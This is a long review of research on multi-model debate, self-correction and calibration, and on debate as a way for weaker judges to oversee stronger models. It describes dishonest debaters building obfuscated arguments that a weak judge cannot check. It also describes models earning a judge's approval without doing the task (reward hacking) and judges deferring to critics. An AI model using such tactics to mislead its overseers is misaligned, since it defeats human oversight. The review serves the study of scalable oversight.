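Zhu and colleagues also trained the models to state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer and to take the other members' confidence into account. They rewarded high confidence when the answer was correct. They prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average, as long as more confident answers are more often correct. Combined with the varied starting answers, this training beat the vote in all eight comparisons for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. On graduate-level science questions, a version trained only to combine answers, with no reward for calibrated confidence, did almost as well, so some of the gain came from the training in general.

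A system can also hold a discussion only when one seems worthwhile. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let a lead model answer alone and consult others only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest doubt. They report accuracy comparable to a full panel's with about 1.3 times the computation of a single model. Their argument that this improves accuracy assumes that a consulted model often has the correct answer when the lead model is unsure. The lead model does not consult the others when it is confident in a wrong answer.

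That gap matters most when the members share an error. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu analyse panels in which each answer reflects an underlying idea, such as a particular understanding of the question. They prove that as the number of identical models grows, a further round becomes less likely to change the idea the panel favours. If enough members give similar answers, those answers eventually influence the next round more than the question does. The more members share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy after the last round. Adding models with similar training data is unlikely to help, since they probably share the misconception. These results are about an idealised model of debate, and some hold only as the panel becomes very large. In the paper's experiments, removing near-duplicate answers between rounds or prompting models to look for misconceptions improved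 accuracy.

### One model correcting itself

When a single model revises its own answers, two rates determine what happens to accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, call them the confidence level (CL), the probability that a correct answer is still correct after a round, and the critique score (CS), the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. Then:

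next accuracy = CL × accuracy + CS × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model keeps 90% of its correct answers and repairs 10% of its wrong ones. If it starts with 60 correct answers out of 100, it spoils 6 of them and repairs 4 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 58%, then to 56% and 55%, and on towards 50%. If the same model starts at 40%, it spoils 4 answers and repairs 6, so accuracy rises towards the same 50%. The limit depends only on the two rates:

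limit = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS)

Yang and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but it is one only for models that start below it, since accuracy falls to the limit in those that start above. This puts good models at a disadvantage. If a model is right 90% of the time and a round of revision makes 2% of its correct answers wrong, it loses 1.8 correct answers per 100 questions. To break even, it must correct 18% of its wrong answers, which are likely to be on the hardest questions.

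They tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. In each round, the model saw the question and its latest answer. They estimated CL and CS from one round and used them to predict the next four rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured curves. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still ended at the same level. When they used an answer key to protect correct answers, so that CL was 1, accuracy rose towards 100%.

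GPT-4's accuracy dropped twice in a row in Huang and colleagues' test, ending at 89%. Applied to those drops, the formula gives about 94% for CL and 32% for CS. If these rates stayed constant, accuracy would level off near 85%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the rates are averages over easy and hard questions. A model may repair some wrong answers in the first round and never repair the others, and CS would then fall in later rounds.

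Near the limit, accuracy hardly changes even though the model is still revising. In the first example, at 50% accuracy, each round would correct 5 answers per 100 and introduce errors into 5 others. Someone reading the revisions would see the 5 real improvements but might miss the 5 new errors.

### Confidence when only one side can win

If accuracy levels off, confidence should too. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* with ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pairs of models debated six policy motions, with one model arguing for and the other against. Each model wrote an opening speech before seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both models rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100, privately in most conditions.

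The experiment had four conditions, each with 60 debates and therefore 120 statements of confidence per round. In one condition, different models debated each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable.

| Average stated chance of winning | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
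|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that could see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so 60 of the 120 sides must win. A calibrated group of debaters would therefore have an average confidence of 50%, whoever won. This makes it possible to measure overconfidence without judging the debates, which is useful because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier verdicts.

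Both sides in a single debate could reasonably expect to win, because each had read its own latest speech but not the opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far in calling high confidence on both sides a mathematical impossibility. Over 60 debates, however, confidence should average 50%, since only one side can win each debate. The actual average of 83.3% is 33 points too high.

The average rise in confidence is an error in itself, whatever the starting level. If a debater puts its chance of winning at 60% but expects to put it at 70% after the next exchange, it already has reason to put it at 70%. A calibrated debater can think a small rise is likely, but only if a less likely, larger fall brings the expected change to zero. Confidence may still rise in individual debates, but when it rises on average in all four conditions, the debaters are responding to something other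 than evidence about who will win. This is clearest for the copies told that their chance was exactly 50%. They started at an average of 50% and had no reason to change it, yet most of their rise came after a single exchange.

This property is also a martingale, but a flat line means something different here than in Choi and colleagues' panels. Their line tracks the probability of giving the correct answer, which should rise if the panel learns anything from discussion. In the debates, the line tracks confidence that an assigned side will win, which should stay flat on average however much the debaters learn. Panel members, unlike debaters, can change their answers, so their confidence in their current answer can properly rise, as long as their accuracy rises by the same amount.

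The debates are limited evidence about truth. A model can win an argument over a policy motion without being right, and a model assigned a side must argue for it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Repeated self-critique and calibration

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, tested self-critique on questions with known answers, so they could compare confidence with accuracy directly. They had four small models answer questions from six sets and state their confidence. The models were one Llama model, one Qwen model, and a version of each trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model then reviewed its reasoning and confidence five times, with access to all its earlier attempts.

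Self-critique did not noticeably improve accuracy. It made calibration worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics. Calibration was measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. On one set of factual questions, self-critique raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.195 to 0.238, while its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.4%. On mathematics problems altered to make memorised solutions useless, the same model was right 38% of the time with a calibration error of 0.61, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. Self-critique left both figures practically unchanged.

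Qwen became more confident with each critique, but Llama became less confident on all the sets shown. Confidence mostly stayed the same in the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Zong and colleagues suggest that repeated critique amplifies a tendency each model already has, and that longer reasoning before the first answer makes confidence more stable.

If accuracy stays the same, falling confidence is no better a guide to truth than rising confidence. Llama's confidence could fall towards the right level or below it, and nobody could tell which without an answer key. On an open question, the change in confidence over five rounds might therefore depend more on which model is used than on the answer.

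As with accuracy, training on known answers improved calibration more than repetition did. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o compare Qwen's answers with reference solutions and critique Qwen's stated confidence, then trained Qwen on those critiques. On questions that require several facts, this cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.226 to 0.179, whereas prompting Qwen to critique itself had raised it to 0.238.

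### Possible causes of rising confidence

Debaters may become more confident because they pay too little attention to how they could lose. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, average confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67% to 70%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other conditions. Telling models that their opponent, actually a copy of themselves, was highly skilled reduced the rise from 11 points to 7. Inattention to the other side therefore seems to explain much of the increase. It does not explain the high starting level, since even the debaters who considered defeat ended 20 points above 50%, the only average that could be right. Prasad and Nguyen cite other research in which training on human preferences made models overconfident. Such training might account for the starting level, but they did not test this.

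A model's confidence may also rise because it is continuing its own earlier text. By the final speech, its input contains two or three of its own speeches, all for one side, and the natural continuation is to keep arguing the same way. The debates are consistent with this explanation but can't separate it from others, because the amount of the model's own text, the length of the exchange and the number of opposing arguments all grow together. A better test would show the same transcript to a fresh copy of the model with no assigned side and ask it for each side's chances. If the fresh copy's confidence stayed level while the debater's rose, the cause would be the debater's role or its authorship of the speeches.

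Members of a panel may also mistake agreement for evidence. After the first round, the copies have read each other's answers, so their later agreement may partly repeat what they read. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of peer support in an experiment with fixed candidate answers. They added up to three short peer messages supporting the correct answer, and with three messages the models' average accuracy rose from 33% to 66%. A typical full response from a peer with the correct answer had about as much effect as two or more of these short messages. Bare support evidently has a large influence on models' answers. Because the messages always supported the correct answer, the gain does not show how well models would resist the same pressure towards a wrong one. The test also measured answers and their probabilities, and did not ask the models how confident they were.

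Finally, revision may remove only the flaws that a critic can detect. If Gemini had added its critic's unverified 1622 date to the answer about the Swedish road, the new version would probably have received more confidence, although it might have been less accurate than the vague one. Zong and colleagues found that self-critique harmed calibration on factual questions, where an invented detail can be hard to spot, and helped slightly in mathematics, where errors more often leave a contradiction. These results are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not examine what the revisions changed. One could test the explanation by planting factual errors in answers, having a model revise the answers after critique, and recording separately whether each revision corrected the error and whether the model's confidence rose.

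## Debates before a weaker judge

In Prasad and Nguyen's policy debates, both sides grew more confident as they argued. A debate can still be useful if it informs a judge who could not have answered the question alone. Irving and colleagues argued that such a judge can reach the right answer if the debaters narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

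One example is counting the primes in a range. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Under the rules, she must say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong, and she does the same for that half. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
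|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge only had to add small numbers and check one candidate. A range of about a billion numbers would take 30 splits instead of four. If Alice had said six, she could have split every range truthfully, and the last number would have matched her claim whichever halves Bob picked.

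Irving and colleagues prove a general version, in which the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. If one model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. In theory, each added turn by an opponent lets the same judge settle harder questions. A debate whose number of turns can grow with the length of the question reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and no time limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the debate, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

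In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. It won on only 74.4% if the dishonest debater could change its digit during the game.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, so Bob can always tell which half contains the lie. It also assumes that the judge is right about the last step and that the question has an answer that breaks down into such steps. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe. A debate follows a single line of argument, which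 may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues against reading the theorem as a guarantee about supervising trained models, because the theorem does not show how training would produce a model that gives the right answers.

### Whether every correct answer has a checkable argument

Researchers have disagreed about the third assumption. Some have argued that every question with a correct answer can be broken into a finite tree of subquestions whose endpoints a person can verify. If so, an honest debater who speaks first always wins a debate of unlimited length. The opponent must dispute a subanswer or concede, and each dispute moves the debate one level closer to an endpoint that the judge will confirm.

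The standard counterexample is a question such as what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If he had fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument of any length could establish it, because the evidence is gone. Defenders of the claim reply that by "correct" they mean the answer people would be justified in giving if they knew everything the models know. Here that would be "nobody can tell", and an opponent who disputed it would have no better answer to offer.

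The reply preserves the claim by lowering what a debate is expected to establish. If no surviving document records when the road to Tornio opened, an ideal debate would end with a range of dates and an admission that the surviving evidence can't narrow it further. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. They say people would notice if debaters claimed ignorance too often, but might not notice when a debater should have claimed it and didn't.

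A second objection is that the rules let a dishonest debater avoid disputing any of the honest debater's subanswers. The dishonest debater can instead build a rival argument, perhaps an endless one, and demand that the honest debater find the mistake in it. Exploring both arguments in parallel would take twice the work but would prevent this, if the honest debater can find the mistake.

### Errors that neither debater can find

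*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater still claims that it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. One of those two statements must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to do much of the work of factoring the number, and no known method can factor it. Bob could beat Alice on the primes below 16 only because he could count them himself.

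Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. Their dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

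The judge sees nearly the same thing in honest and dishonest cases: a long argument in which every step checked so far has held up. If a flawed argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks 20 at random, it will pass 98% of the time. A sound argument always passes, so passing raises the odds that an argument is sound by only about 2%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. An expert's real reasons may meet neither condition, because they rest on experience that the expert cannot explain to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues similarly that even if a model's own computation is short, the version a person could check step by step may be too long for the model to write out.

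### What prover-estimator debate proves

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues respond by changing the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. The prover earns points by correctly predicting how the estimator's probability for a claim will differ from the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's numbers.

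Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which means the argument fails. The prover gains nothing by picking a subclaim, because any it picks will be true nine times out of ten, which matches the estimator's probability. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the error.

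Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can get a positive expected score against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, needing only limited extra computation, against which wrong answers score almost nothing on average. If an honest prover can meet those two conditions on nearly all questions and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the trained prover answers nearly all of them correctly.

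Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. Now suppose a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims to be true. A single error makes the conclusion false, but if the error is equally likely to be in any subclaim, each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for the first argument and 100,000 for the second.

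The estimator can defeat a sound argument if the argument is unstable, so the protocol will reject some correct answers. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example because every step matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending those to a proof checker. They also say that the guarantee applies to average scores, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. Their proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find one. The original version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

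### Experiments with hidden texts, 2022 to 2024

To test debate, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot work out alone. Most early studies did this by hiding a long story from the judge and asking comprehension questions about it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference either.

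Longer exchanges with quotations worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and Rein, 2023) again used human debaters, who could show the judge short passages from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer, and half the time it is the wrong one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with models and added a program that marked each quotation as genuine or unverified.

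| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person as judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, the judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. This is good evidence that two informed opponents can convey what they know to an uninformed judge. On an open question, though, neither debater has a text hidden from the judge to quote from.

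Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, where its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but on those without a hidden text it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The number of turns hardly mattered. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants must argue for a wrong answer. When the consultant could choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong, so the judge's approval was almost worthless as evidence. Judges in a debate were much better at spotting a wrong choice.

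Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters, but these studies used debaters without training them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters were trained to win, but found no such effect for consultants. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training through debate with a fixed, weak judge made models less likely to earn the judge's approval without doing the task properly.

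### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to tasks with nothing hidden and used newer models. The proposer and critic are copies of one model, and the critic is free to agree with the proposed solution. They exchange two rounds of rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judges the debate.

The experiments compared four formats. In full debate, the judge sees the proposer's solution, the critic's critique and the rebuttals. Opening-only debate leaves out the rebuttals. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the solution. The code tasks were nearly 1,000 programming-contest problems, and the logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new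 one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds over 700 hard mathematics problems.

The second column of the table gives gains in accuracy, in percentage points. The other columns give macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 explained below.

| Task, debater and judge | Accuracy gain, full debate over consultancy | Full debate | Opening-only debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
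| Logic, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +10.9 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +10.8 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +7.6 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +5.0 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +2.5 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
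| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.3 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

The top five gains are statistically significant, but the bottom three could be due to chance. The last column helps explain the gain in mathematics. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it, and 0.746 after full debate. The 5-point gain over consultancy therefore mostly reflects the harm done by one-sided advocacy. On logic, and on code for the stronger Qwen pair, debate also clearly beat showing the judge the solution alone.

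Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong solutions. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both formats, but accepted about 62% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 33% in debate. A correct solution was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one in consultancy, and 2.9 times as likely in debate. Because 74% of all the solutions were correct, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 81% in consultancy to 89% in debate. If only 20% had been correct, that share would have been 28% in consultancy and 42% in debate at the same acceptance rates, so most accepted solutions would have been wrong in both formats.

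Elasky and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges too agreeable. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

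A researcher named Julian objected in a comment on the post that the measure, macro-F1, might favour debate even if its judges were no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Macro-F1 tends to be higher when verdicts are balanced. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted as many solutions as the real judges did. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the random judges' scores differed by about 1 point between formats, compared with 14 points for the real judges. They also used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, which is zero for any random judge. By this measure, debate was significantly better in the same five cases. That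 answers the objection, though the gains look smaller in plain accuracy, at 7.6 points instead of 14 for the Qwen pair. The 14-point gain also depended on the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

### Judges that follow the critic

In the preprint's five code and logic pairings, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues also checked whether judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. Judges that gained from debate had done so in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the other cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had written.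 These patterns are only a hypothesis because they come from five pairings.

A judge that works through a problem itself may still be swayed by the critic. In the code and mathematics tests, the gpt-oss judge's recall was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. For the stronger Qwen pair, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47. These drops overstate the critics' influence, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judges are mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. A cleaner test would give the judge the same solutions with and without a mistaken critique. The critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same model family, which makes shared errors more likely.

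If the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, rebuttals can add little. Removing them lowered macro-F1 on logic from 0.906 to 0.896 for the Gemini pair and from 0.773 to 0.761 for the Opus pair. On code and mathematics, the score sometimes rose without them. Where debate helped in the preprint, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, so one independent critique provided almost all the benefit with less computation.

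The experiment gives good reason to doubt that free-form rebuttals help a judge. But it did not test the theory's claim that each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions, because the rebuttals did not have to narrow the dispute as Bob's choices do in the prime-counting game. The critic could also agree with the proposer, so Julian described the format as a grader with extra prompting, not an adversarial debate. The experiment did not cover training either, where later speeches might still teach debaters something.

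### Contested factual claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject with less exact answers than code or logic and one on which more people hold strong opinions. It used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of GPT-4o argued from supplied sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

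Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Among sceptics, it was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of debate's advantage came from protecting judges against a misleading adviser. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

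Debate also improved judges' calibration, though from a poor level. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only moderately above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy again had no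 significant effect. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Models gained less consistently as judges. Without any instruction to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's result suggests that a judge can do much worse with a debate than without one.

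The studies also disagree about the claim behind the proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and the advantage grew with their skill. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that truth and falsehood were equally persuasive in one-to-one conversations with people who were unsure. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Those conversations had no opponent to refute the lie, whereas Khan and colleagues' debaters had both an opponent and the text that settled the question.

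## Searching a tree of answers and attacks

In most of the debates described so far, each answer faced a single critique, so the verdict could depend on which objection the critic raised. An argument tree reduces this dependence by including many critiques of every answer and many replies to every critique. Arcadia Alignment built such trees to measure how accuracy changes as a procedure searches harder for an answer that a weaker judge will accept.

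### Scoring an answer by its strongest attack

Each tree has *N* answers to a question and *M* critiques of each answer. The deepest version also has *R* rebuttals of each critique. For each complete path, the judge replies "yes" if the answer is correct or "no" if it isn't. The path's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The procedure then works backwards. It favours the highest-scoring rebuttal of each critique, because the proposer writes the rebuttals and its role is to defend the answer. It then favours the lowest-scoring critique of each answer, because the critic's role is to defeat the answer. Finally, it favours the answer with the highest remaining score. Game theorists call this minimax, since the proposer maximises a score that the critic minimises.

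A rule called best-of-*n* sets how strongly the procedure favours the top answer. It draws *n* answers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers rank from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest), then:

P(selecting the answer of rank *r*) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the chance of selecting the top answer is 2% when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The critic follows the same rule, but with the ranking reversed and *m* draws instead of *n*. Because the formula gives every probability directly, the researchers could vary *n* and *m* without generating new text.

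A small hypothetical tree shows why the scoring rule matters.

| | Score after critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.3 |

The wrong answer wins if scores are averaged, but the correct one wins if the strongest attack decides. The correct answer wins under the second rule only because the search found the critique that lowered the wrong answer's score to 0.3. If a critic produces that objection once in 50 attempts on average, a set of three critiques will include it 6% of the time and a set of 50 will include it 64% of the time. More attempts won't help if the critic is unable to produce the objection at all.

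Scoring each answer by its strongest attack can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.5 and the wrong answer scores 0.3. One misleading critique that lowered the correct answer to 0.2 would make the wrong answer win, and a larger set of critiques is more likely to contain such a critique. A rebuttal can undo the effect of a misleading critique, but it can also undo the effect of a sound one. If the wrong answer's best rebuttal raised its score from 0.3 to 0.6 and the correct answer stayed at 0.5, the wrong answer would again win.

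### Results on 28 questions

Most of Arcadia Alignment's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic, with the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as judge. The 28 questions were programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each has a definite right answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. They chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts.

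Each tree had 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Generating a tree cost roughly $500, and judging it added only about $3.

The researchers first left out the critic and selected the answers that the judge liked. On the coding problems, the win rate (the judge's average score for the selected answer) rose as *n* increased, but accuracy fell. On the ARC puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

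Adding a critic reversed the decline on the coding problems. The win rate went down and accuracy went up, and the Lean proofs showed the same pattern. On an open question, someone would see only the win rate and might conclude that the procedure without a critic was better.

A round of rebuttals raised accuracy further on code and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where the win rate rose sharply. This may be because the prompt told the proposer to defend its proof whatever the critic had found. A judge that cannot run Lean can do little to check a confident claim that a lemma exists. The gains on code and ARC are larger than one would expect from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which removing rebuttals hardly affected the judge's verdicts. In that experiment, the judge assessed one solution at a time, and there was no search through a pool for the highest-scoring one.

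Extra rounds also use more computation, which could have raised accuracy without any criticism. To test this, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens (units of text) as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Accuracy rose in all three domains. Debate still did better on code and ARC, but extra thinking helped more than debate on Lean.

### Why choosing the strongest critique added little

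In the small tree, the correct answer won because the critic picked its best attack. But in the experiment, increasing *m* from 1 to 10 brought no measurable gain in any of the three domains. This is partly because the baseline was hard to beat. When *m* is 1, an answer's score is its average over all 50 critiques, so even the "unoptimised" critic had 50 attempts.

A follow-up comment on the results compares two ways of using the same number of critiques. Averaging the judge's scores across the critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had little further effect except on coding problems with rebuttals. This suggests that, for most of these questions, extra critiques helped by making the judge's score less noisy, and less often by providing a single decisive objection.

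Stronger critics helped on five of the ten coding problems. One of the five asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* branches of length *M*. Sonnet guessed a formula that matched the one sample in the problem. A weak critique calculated an average of 6 steps for two branches of length 1, which matched the formula, and the judge scored the answer 0.59. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps for the same case and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell to 0.

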